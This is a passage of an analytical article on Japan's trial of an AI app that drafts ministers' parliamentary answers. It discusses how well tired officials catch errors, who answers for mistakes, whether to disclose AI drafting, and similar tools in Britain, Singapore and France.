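So the app could improve answers on the busiest nights, when the alternative is a rushed draft by a tired official. On a quieter day, it may be better to read the main documents first and generate a draft afterwards. An official who knows the documents is also better prepared for follow-up questions. (The participants weren't checking a finished text on a subject they worked on every day, so the effect on officials may be smaller.)

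People also often accept incorrect AI output. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Officials should catch more errors than these participants did, because they have more at stake and a senior colleague will read their work.

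Even experts can miss an AI's errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers attributed each score to either a person or an AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the experts were more likely to leave a harsh score uncorrected if they thought it came from an AI.

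Officials may also leave mistakes in because fixing them takes effort. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value after flagging an error. An official who suspects that a figure is out of date has to find the new one, possibly by calling a colleague at 11 p.m., and may be tempted to treat the old one as close enough. The same experiment found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a division could give the final check to the person who is most sceptical of it.

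Highlighting parts of a draft can also help officials catch mistakes. In an older experiment in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, people reviewing AI text found 17% of the omissions without highlighting and about half with it. The version that highlighted the most text also made them 43% to 61% slower, which would use up much of the time the app is supposed to save.

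Errors get through in government work. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report on its welfare compliance system, which the consultancy Deloitte had written for about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid part of the fee. Anyone could have found these mistakes by looking up the references, but neither Deloitte nor the department did so before publication.

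Several people read each Diet answer before the minister does, which gives them more chances to catch errors. Suppose a ministry's drafts contain five errors on a busy day and each reader catches 80% of the errors they see. The first reader would miss one error a day, and the second would miss about one every five such days. But the second reader will catch that many only by checking the sources again. If the bureau chief assumes the drafter has already checked them, one error will still get through each busy day.

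### When checking is easier than writing

Checking an answer can be much easier than writing one. An official who sees "212 towns have applied" next to the relevant line of a table can confirm it in seconds, but would take far longer to find the table, choose the figure and write the sentence. People writing from scratch also copy figures wrongly and miss past answers, though nobody seems to have measured how often Japanese officials do so. The app could therefore make some mistakes and still produce better answers than a tired person working alone.

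The Canadian legal experts, by contrast, spent longer judging documents than writing answers. They wrote answers to eight questions in two to three hours, or about 15 to 23 minutes each. They later took more than an hour per question on average to judge whether the documents that several systems had retrieved were relevant. Zhao and colleagues had expected judging to be faster than writing. It wasn't a controlled comparison, and judging long court decisions from several systems is a bigger job than checking a short draft. But it shows that having the documents isn't enough for a quick check if the official still has to read them all to find the relevant passage.

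A list of sources can also be misleading. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that up to 57% of citations did not reflect what the model had relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes between naming a source that didn't influence the answer and leaving out one that did. An unused source is acceptable if it supports the sentence, but an omitted source is more dangerous. If a wrong deadline in the draft came from an old set of prepared answers that isn't on the list, an official could check every listed document and still not find the error's source.

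Checking should be easiest for a routine answer that repeats settled wording. The app could copy the last answer word for word, as the Italian system does with quotations, and highlight any changes it then makes. The official would need to check only those changes and whether the old answer still applies. For an answer on a new policy, the app would have much less to copy, so the official would have to check nearly every sentence.

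## Who is responsible for an answer that AI drafted?

Article 63 of Japan's constitution requires the prime minister and other ministers to appear in the Diet when either house needs them to answer or explain something. The literal text requires only attendance, but the government has long accepted that ministers also have a duty to answer. The article doesn't mention who writes the answers.

The duty matters because voters don't choose ministers directly. The Diet is the only one of the three branches of government whose members the public elects, as Masaomi Kimizuka (2021) points out in *国会・内閣・地方自治*, a textbook-style account of the constitution. After the Second World War, the occupation authorities wanted the constitution to name the Diet's right to question the government. According to Shinichiro Tanaka's *幻の質問権* (2007), Japanese officials dropped that right while working on the text.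 Stronger rules on questions went into the Diet Act instead, under heavy pressure from the occupation authorities.

Until 1999, senior officials known as government delegates could routinely answer on a minister's behalf. A law passed that year abolished the system so that politicians would do more of the debating. *国会審議活性化法の立法過程* (2001), by Kazuko Ito of the lower house's legislation bureau, traces how the law came about. The reform changed who speaks in committee, but officials kept writing the answers. Ministers have therefore always relied on other people's words, and the constitution treats a draft from an app no differently from one by a junior official.

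### Who answers for a mistake?

The Digital Agency likewise leaves the policy judgments and the final text to officials, and the minister answers to the Diet for that text. The agency doesn't guarantee the drafts, so a ministry that relies on a bad one can't pass the responsibility back to the agency.

Suppose nobody had caught the promise in the bus stop example to simplify the procedure before next summer, and the land minister had read it out. When summer came, the lawmaker would ask why nothing had changed. Blaming the app would be no better an excuse than blaming a junior official. The minister would have to keep the promise or correct the answer.

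If the finance minister had told another committee that the procedure would stay the same, the government might also have to prepare a "unified view", which no law defines. A minister presents this statement to the committee to settle the government's position after lawmakers have pointed out that ministers' answers don't match.

The minister who gave an answer may have left office by the time someone asks who is responsible for it. Hisashi Matsumoto, who announced the plan to draft answers with AI, is no longer digital minister. Toshiharu Furukawa, whom 日本時事新聞 profiled in November 2026, now holds the post and has to deal with whatever Matsumoto told the Diet.

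Responsibility is harder to divide inside a ministry. The official who checked the draft late at night is the easiest person to blame, but the mistake may have come from the way the app ranks old and new documents, which the official can't see and only the agency and its contractor can fix. It would be fair to hold the ministry responsible for the answer and the agency for repairing the app, but the agency would then need to hear about mistakes, including the ones officials catch in time. It is collecting users' comments during the trial but doesn't seem to have announced a permanent procedure for reporting errors.

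### "This answer was also drafted by Gennai"

In late May 2026, five months before the drafting app's launch, Mizuho Umemura of Sanseito, a nationalist opposition party, asked about Gennai in a plenary session of the upper house. She asked how much generative AI was reducing officials' workload and how much the government had used it for that day's answers. She also warned against formulaic answers, even when officials use AI.

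Matsumoto replied, "This answer was also drafted by Gennai." Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, relays the exchange from a report that the Japanese outlet ITmedia published on 27 May. Matsumoto said it was difficult to put a number on AI's share of the whole process. For his own answers, staff write a draft with Gennai and check the facts, and he reviews and approves the text before he delivers it. (Ministries get the full text of plenary questions in advance, so Gennai had presumably drafted a reply to a question about whether Gennai had drafted the reply.)

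The remark may have made the AI's role sound larger than it was. Officials couldn't use the drafting app on real questions yet, so Matsumoto's staff probably used the chat app or other Gennai tools. "Drafted" could also mean anything from an outline to a nearly finished text.

Matsumoto gave more detail at a press conference on 2 June, after an editorial on 31 May criticised the use of AI for Diet answers. SendTech Times' *Japan’s Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers* reports that he said Gennai finds relevant systems and past answers and sometimes creates the structure of a draft. He denied that its output came only from the internet. He said that staff revise the drafts and check the details before he gets them, and that the government should avoid using AI text unchanged as far as possible. He added that the government would have to check any AI text it did use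 unchanged even more closely.

That exception is the weak point in his defence, because officials are most likely to leave a draft unchanged when they don't have time to check it closely.

Matsumoto also said that ministers read out prepared answers in the full house, while in committees he speaks in his own words. A mistake in a draft for the full house is therefore more likely to reach the minutes word for word. In committee, the minister might drop the faulty sentence, but he might also add a mistake that no official has checked.

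He accepted the editorial's point that lawmakers should submit their questions earlier, since some arrive at 6 or 7 p.m. and keep officials busy until late at night even with Gennai. He also accepted its point that debate in the Diet would lose its meaning if both sides relied on AI.

### Would answers become more uniform or evasive?

The usual reply to Umemura's worry about formulaic language is that Diet answers are already formulaic, as the Justice Ministry's draft on assistant judges shows. Matsumoto was more optimistic in the upper house, where he argued that if AI shortens preparation, staff can spend more time on the content and write answers that are less formulaic and "more courteous and constructive".

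Both replies are reasonable, but neither fully answers her. Today the land ministry and the justice ministry each repeat their own old phrases. If every ministry drafts with the same app, their answers may also start to resemble each other, at least in structure. And Matsumoto's prediction depends on officials using the saved time to work on the content, rather than going home or starting on the next question.

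The claim that AI would make answers more *evasive* is an inference from how the app works, and it goes further than Umemura did. If earlier ministers declined to answer a question, the document library will contain their refusals, and the app will probably suggest refusing again. An official might do the same, but would have to type out the reason and might notice that it no longer applies.

The contradiction check could make this worse. Suppose a new minister wants to say frankly that the vacancies among assistant judges are a problem. The check might correctly flag that this differs from every past answer, and a cautious official might then delete the statement, even though it was the only sentence that answered the question.

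The app could also make evasion easier to spot. It breaks a question into parts, so a bureau chief could check which ones the draft leaves unanswered. The people in charge would then decide whether the ministry answers them.

A minister can easily avoid a question without AI. In June 2026 opposition lawmakers asked Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about a magazine's allegation that her secretary had posted videos attacking rival candidates. J-CAST News reports that on 4 June she refused to subscribe to the magazine to listen to a recording it had published. The next day she said she had checked the recording but couldn't confirm that the voice was her secretary's. On 22 June she offered to submit the secretary's account to the committee's directors in writing. Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of the opposition Communist Party, called this effectively a refusal to answer in *首相、動画めぐり答弁拒否* (2026).

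Neither report connects her replies with AI. A better search for past answers wouldn't have changed much, because the dispute was over what the prime minister was willing to explain.

Scholars also worried about empty debates before the app existed, and formulaic answers are only a small part of that problem. In *民主主義における国会審議の再定位*, Yasue Nukatsuka, an emeritus professor at Tohoku University, gives the example of a 2023 law on promoting understanding of LGBT people. After years of argument between the parties, a lower house committee debated the bill for about two hours and passed it the same day.

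Outsiders could test how the app affects answers, since the minutes are public. They could count how often ministers decline to answer and measure how similar the wording is across ministries, before and after January 2027. A scandal or a new cabinet could also change both numbers, so it would help to compare ministries that use the app heavily with ones that hardly use it.

### Is "political judgment" only a writing style?

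A different objection, which no critic seems to have made publicly, is that the app's "political judgment" mode appears to give a language model part of the ministers' job. Ministers decide which political considerations matter, and civil servants are supposed to stay neutral, but this mode makes the model reflect those considerations.

The natural defence is that the mode only changes the wording. Officials have always written with politics in mind, choosing a sympathetic opening, leaving out an awkward admission and avoiding phrases the opposition could use. The minister can still reject the draft.

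This defence works for tone, but not for the promise to simplify the procedure before next summer. If a draft begins "I take seriously the point that small towns find the paperwork hard", nobody has to do anything differently the next day. An official could check two versions of a draft by asking whether the ministry would have to act differently if the minister chose one over the other. If so, the difference is one of policy, and somebody with the authority to decide it should do so before the text goes any further.

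An official drafting for a minister can ask the minister's secretaries what the minister wants to stress. The app has only the developers' instructions, the registered answer policy and whatever the official types in. If the developers take "political" to mean defending the government's record, every ministry will get drafts that lean that way, even under a new government that came to power by criticising that record.

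The agency could solve much of this by renaming and narrowing the mode. A "sympathetic tone" setting that isn't allowed to add commitments would still help officials, and would fit better with the agency's assurance that it won't delegate judgment to AI. If a ministry wants a draft to reflect political considerations, the minister's office could write them down in a sentence or two, so the official knows whose they are.

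### Should lawmakers be told?

Umemura asked how far the government had used AI for that day's answers, and Matsumoto told her. She doesn't seem to have demanded that ministers disclose this every time, so the case for a general disclosure rule again rests mostly on analysis.

If lawmakers knew that a ministry drafts with the app, they could look for its typical mistakes, such as an outdated rule with a genuine citation. According to デジタル庁's August presentation, one purpose of Gennai is to show society the usefulness of AI, its problems and the right ways to use it. Disclosing the app's use in drafting Diet answers would be a good way to start doing that.

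Ministries don't give their draft answers to the questioner before a meeting, but people can sometimes read them afterwards. For example, a lawyer's website carries the Ministry of Justice's answer sheet for Katsuo Yakura's question about court data, with the name of the department that prepared it at the top. So one reply, that the government has never disclosed its drafts and that nobody asks which official wrote a sentence, is too strong.

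A better reply is that lawmakers would soon learn nothing from a simple label. If officials use Gennai to search for past answers on nearly every question, nearly every answer involves AI. Matsumoto's difficulty in giving a number is also real. If the app writes 200 words and officials replace 150 of them, the remaining 50 might be a polite opening or the whole substance of the answer.

A minister may not know that AI helped draft an answer. An official could have used one of Gennai's agents, or a different AI service, and then sent a colleague the text without mentioning it. The minister could then unintentionally mislead the Diet by saying that no AI had been involved.

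The most practical solution would be to add a line to the answer sheet, next to the name of the responsible division director. For the bus stop answer, it could read, "First draft by the app; figures and commitments checked by the road transport division." The line would take a few seconds to write, give the minister something reliable to say if a lawmaker asked, and help the ministry trace an error later. Reading it aloud before every answer seems unnecessary and, in most committees, would use up the lawmaker's time.

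One risk of disclosure is that a minister in trouble over a false statement might blame the software. The line on the sheet should make that harder, because it also shows who checked the draft.

### If lawmakers write their questions with AI

Article 63 also applies regardless of who wrote the question, and lawmakers already get help from their staff. The cross-party study group that wants the Diet to adopt AI argues that the legislature can't keep telling ministries and companies to become more productive with AI while doing nothing itself. The group also hopes AI will strengthen the Diet's oversight of the government.

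A lawmaker with two or three assistants can't read thirty years of minutes, but can use an AI model to search them for places where a ministry contradicted itself. That might well reduce the advantage of a ministry with a whole division working on the same subject.

The number of questions could become a problem, mainly with written questions, because committee timetables limit oral ones. If 50 lawmakers each used AI to submit one written question a week during a 150-day ordinary session, they would submit about 1,070, three times as many as the lower house had in the ordinary session of 2025. Ministries could also use AI to draft the replies, but the cabinet would still have to approve each one.

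The Diet could respond by capping written questions, but a cap would affect almost only the opposition. Jiji Press reports that the ruling parties submitted no written questions in the special session that ended in July 2026. Junya Ogawa, who leads the Centrist Reform Alliance, said that such questions "play a very important role in ensuring accountability to the people" and was worried that there were too few of them.

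The bus stop case illustrates the editorial's concern about both sides relying on AI. If the lawmaker had used a language model to write the questions from public documents, they would probably have been about which attachments the ministry had dropped and why it had waited until September. The drafting app, working from similar documents, would have predicted both questions and helped the official prepare good answers. The exchange would have gone smoothly without anyone mentioning the surveyor's drawing.

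AI could still have helped both sides with the wording. But if the lawmaker's office had skipped the conversation with the mayor, or the official had skipped the briefing, the minister would have had no reason to offer a review.

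## How do other governments use AI to answer parliamentary questions?

Singapore already has a tool that drafts replies to parliamentary questions. Britain's main tool for parliamentary work searches and summarises but doesn't draft. France has trained a model to summarise proposed legislation.

### Searching the record in Britain

A team in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built Parlex, a research tool for civil servants. According to DSIT's *Parlex*, an official description from December 2025, the tool covers parliamentary debates recorded in Hansard since 2020 and written questions since 2014. It turns each text and the user's query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the closest matches, so it can find relevant remarks that share no keywords with the query.

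A language model can then summarise the results, with links to the originals. Parlex puts a pink border around anything the model wrote, and its "about" page warns users never to treat a summary as a definitive source.

Ministers' offices use Parlex to prepare for debates, and teams working on bills use it to find out what members of parliament (MPs) think. An earlier project page, *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, presented it as a way to anticipate how parliament would receive a new policy. DSIT now says Parlex isn't meant to predict the outcome of bills or policies. Japan's app relies a little more on prediction, because it has to anticipate what a lawmaker will ask in order to suggest follow-up questions.

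The only time figures for Parlex seem to come from interviews with three users. They took one to three minutes to research one parliamentarian with Parlex, and estimated 30 to 60 minutes without it. The difference is large enough that Parlex probably saves time on this task, but looking up an MP's views is only a small part of answering a question. DSIT was still evaluating Parlex when it claimed that the tool cuts research "from hours to minutes".

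Parlex had about 400 registered users in December 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 700 active users, according to *Building better government*, a page from the team that built Parlex. The Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office have had the tool since November 2025, but it is still in beta.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a more specialised tool, ParliAI, which emails staff a report of the questions and speeches relevant to them. During a two-week test in April 2024, everything it selected was relevant, compared with 7% of written questions and 13% of spoken contributions under the previous approach. ONS Data Science Campus' *ParliAI* reports these results but not how many relevant items the tool missed, which would matter more to someone looking for a minister's past commitments.

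### Britain's written questions

Besides Parlex, British departments have general AI tools that officials can use to draft answers to written questions. Departments should answer an ordinary written question within five working days and a "named day" question by the date the MP specifies. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Written Parliamentary Questions* sets out these deadlines and the government's standard of answering 85% on time.

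The health department falls well short of this. Between December 2024 and November 2025 it answered 60% of ordinary questions and 55% of named day questions on time. It receives about 90 written questions a day, and 544 arrived on 1 September 2025, when parliament returned from its summer break. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Chair to the Department of Health and Social Care* (2026) summarises a letter in which the department put the cost at more than £250,000 a month. The department is exploring AI, but says it can't fully automate the final checks or the minister's review.

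In an April 2025 reply, the British government confirmed that staff could use AI to help draft answers and that policy officials review every response. The reply appears in *Government Departments* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The Department for Work and Pensions also requires the software licence holder to review the output, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025).

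Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, said in February 2026 that the UK government doesn't collect data on the share of parliamentary answers that officials research or draft with AI. She also said that the government has a general AI playbook but no cross-government guidance specifically on parliamentary questions (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026).

The education department has given the most detailed account. Josh MacAlister, one of its ministers, told the Procedure Committee on 17 June 2026 that AI was "very limited, if of any use" in answering written questions there. Tony Foot, the department's chief operating officer, explained what takes the time. Staff assign 95% of questions to a policy team on time, and the team writes a draft. Special advisers, who are political appointees, must then clear every answer before a minister does. If an adviser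 is busy for a few hours, the draft may not reach the minister until the day it is due, when the minister may have no time to read it.

Officials also had about 19% of their draft answers sent back to redo in the second half of 2025, and 12% in early 2026. If AI was as little use as MacAlister said, it can't have contributed much to this improvement.

Other departments have saved time at the start of the process by downloading questions automatically and grouping similar ones. Foot put the gain at about 20% in "processing efficiency" but didn't explain how it was measured. The figure seems to cover handling questions, not writing answers. Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the House of Commons also added an AI feature that lists earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one. Staff then review the matches.

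MacAlister would like to go further and have a language model write first drafts from a collection of the department's policy positions, much as Japan's app does from its document library. Helen Hayes, who chairs the Education Committee, objected that people expect a minister's judgment, not "something that a machine has spat out to meet a deadline". MacAlister replied that many written questions are just requests for information.

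He has a point about those questions. If an MP asks how many towns have applied for a subsidy, the answer doesn't require the minister's judgment. Hayes' objection is stronger when the MP asks why so few have applied or what the government will do about it.

Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House of Commons, told the Procedure Committee a week later that he expected departments to use AI, but that ministers should ask where an answer came from before signing it off. He also wondered whether AI was one reason MPs were asking so many more questions.

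### Drafting replies in Singapore

Singapore's Hansard Analysis Tool is the closest equivalent to Japan's drafting app. Officials use it to search the official reports of parliament and to draft speeches and replies to questions. It is part of GovText, a text analysis platform from the government's technology agency, GovTech. Officials log in with their ordinary government accounts. GovTech's *GovText* lists the tool separately from the platform's experimental tools, so it appears to be in regular service. GovTech doesn't seem to have published any measurements of the tool's speed or accuracy.

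The tool drafts replies using material retrieved from past sittings. Chua writes in *Training LLMs to Draft Replies to Parliamentary Questions* that the drafts are usually good, but the length or style may be wrong, and an official may have to rework them. Developers can add more instructions or examples of good replies to each request, but processing the extra text costs more.

Training a model specifically to write parliamentary replies, the subject of Chua's post, could reduce that cost because the model would already write in the right style. It would still need retrieval to find last week's answer, and it might repeat old phrases too often.

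Singapore also has a tool that anyone can use to search its parliamentary reports. Open Government Products, a government development team, built Pair Search with parliament, and the Parliament of Singapore's *AI-powered search engine for Singapore's Hansard Reports* (2024) invites the public to try it. Opposition politicians and journalists can look for contradictions in the reports with the same tool that the ministry uses. Japan's Diet minutes are also public, but the AI search app on Gennai is for government staff.

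*AI-powered search engine makes S'pore Parliament debates more accessible* (Goh, 2024), a Straits Times article, gives the team's own example of a search for "Covid-19 rapid testing". Parliament's older search engine returned eight irrelevant documents among its top results, while all ten of Pair Search's top results were relevant. By April 2024, about 2,700 people had made 8,300 searches of parliamentary records with Pair Search.

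Of the users who clicked on at least one result, 84% clicked on one in the first ten. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it leaves out people who saw nothing worth clicking, and a click doesn't mean the document answered the question. Officials who tested the tool had mixed opinions. One liked being able to preview each result, while another got irrelevant results and went back to the old search engine.

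Open Government Products' *Pair Search* still describes the tool as a pilot. Officials can also search Hansard from Pair, the government's general AI assistant, which had 94,559 users a month, according to Open Government Products' *Pair*. The team estimates the time Pair saves across all tasks but gives no separate figure for parliamentary replies.

### Summaries of legislation in France

The French government fine-tuned an existing language model (trained it further on examples) to write neutral summaries of legislative proposals. Officials need these summaries for bench memoranda, the notes a minister uses during a debate, and for meetings between ministries. *LLaMandement* (2024) describes the model, which the government released publicly along with its training data, so outsiders can test it.

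A summary is easier to check than a minister's answer because everything it needs should be in the proposal. An official can compare the two texts and see whether something is missing. The summary also doesn't commit the government to anything. Slides from the tax administration, the DGFiP, describe the project as an exploration of what generative AI can do, so they don't establish that it is in regular use.

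It is less clear whether French ministries use AI to answer written questions. In the Assemblée nationale's *Usage de l'intelligence artificielle dans les réponses ministérielles*, Julien Rancoule, a member of the National Assembly, asked the government what the ministries' current practices were.

### Five working days or one night

Suppose a British MP asks why towns have to supply a surveyor's drawing for every bus stop, and the answer is due in a week. An official has time to generate a draft with AI, ask the colleague who runs the subsidy about the drawing, and produce another draft if the minister's adviser dislikes the first. In Japan, the official might get the same question at 6 p.m. for a committee meeting at 9 the next morning. The colleague may have gone home, and the minister still needs a briefing before the meeting.

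A faster first draft is worth less in Britain than in Japan. If it saves half an hour on Tuesday but the answer then waits until Friday for an adviser, the MP gets it no sooner. The department still saves half an hour of work, which adds up at 90 questions a day. In Japan, the same half hour could let an official catch the last train, unless the answer is waiting for another ministry. But Japanese officials also have much less time to find a mistake in the draft.

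Written questions suit a language model better in other ways too. The official has the complete question, whereas for an oral answer the app may have only a vague outline to work from. The official also doesn't have to guess the follow-ups, because the MP can't ask any until the answer arrives. In many written questions, the MP asks for a figure or a date, which an official can check against a source.

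A written answer has to be complete, but a minister in committee can explain further if the lawmaker looks unconvinced. A tired official might therefore accept a slightly vague draft of an oral answer that would be unsuitable as a written reply.

Japan could usefully track the share of drafts that senior people send back, as Britain does. Suppose the app saves officials 20 minutes on each of 100 answers, about 33 hours in total, but raises the number of redrafts from 10 to 15. If each redraft takes an hour, the ministry still saves about 28 hours. That is clearly worthwhile when officials have days to answer, but it might not be when they have only one night, because a draft sent back at 11 p.m. can keep several people at work, including those who have to approve it again.

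### What is unusual about Japan's trial

Drafting itself isn't new, since Singapore's officials can already do it. The Japanese app stands out more for the range of steps it covers:

| Tool | Searches past records | Drafts answers | Suggests follow-up questions | Checks for contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's drafting app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hansard Analysis Tool, Singapore | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
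| Pair Search, Singapore | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Parlex, Britain | Yes | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Digital Agency's app has a built-in step for suggesting likely follow-up questions, along with a list of things to check at the question briefing. An official in Singapore could presumably ask a general chatbot for likely follow-up questions. The Japanese app also draws on prepared answers that ministers never delivered, while Parlex uses only public parliamentary data.

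Gennai is open to about 180,000 people, far more than use Parlex, but Singapore's government chatbot is also widely used. Around 80% of Singapore's roughly 150,000 public officers had used it by November 2025, according to the digital ministry's *response to PQ on Progress of Adopting AI Tools within Public Service* (2025). Only some officials in Japan and Singapore prepare parliamentary answers, and neither government seems to have published how many of them use AI for it.

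The overnight deadline is the hardest part of the Japanese trial to compare with other countries. Singapore's ministers also answer questions orally, and officials can use the Hansard Analysis Tool for those replies, but GovTech has published no results for work under time pressure. The British figures cover researching parliamentarians, selecting relevant material and processing written questions. None of them measures how well an official can check an AI draft late at night when the minister needs it the next morning.
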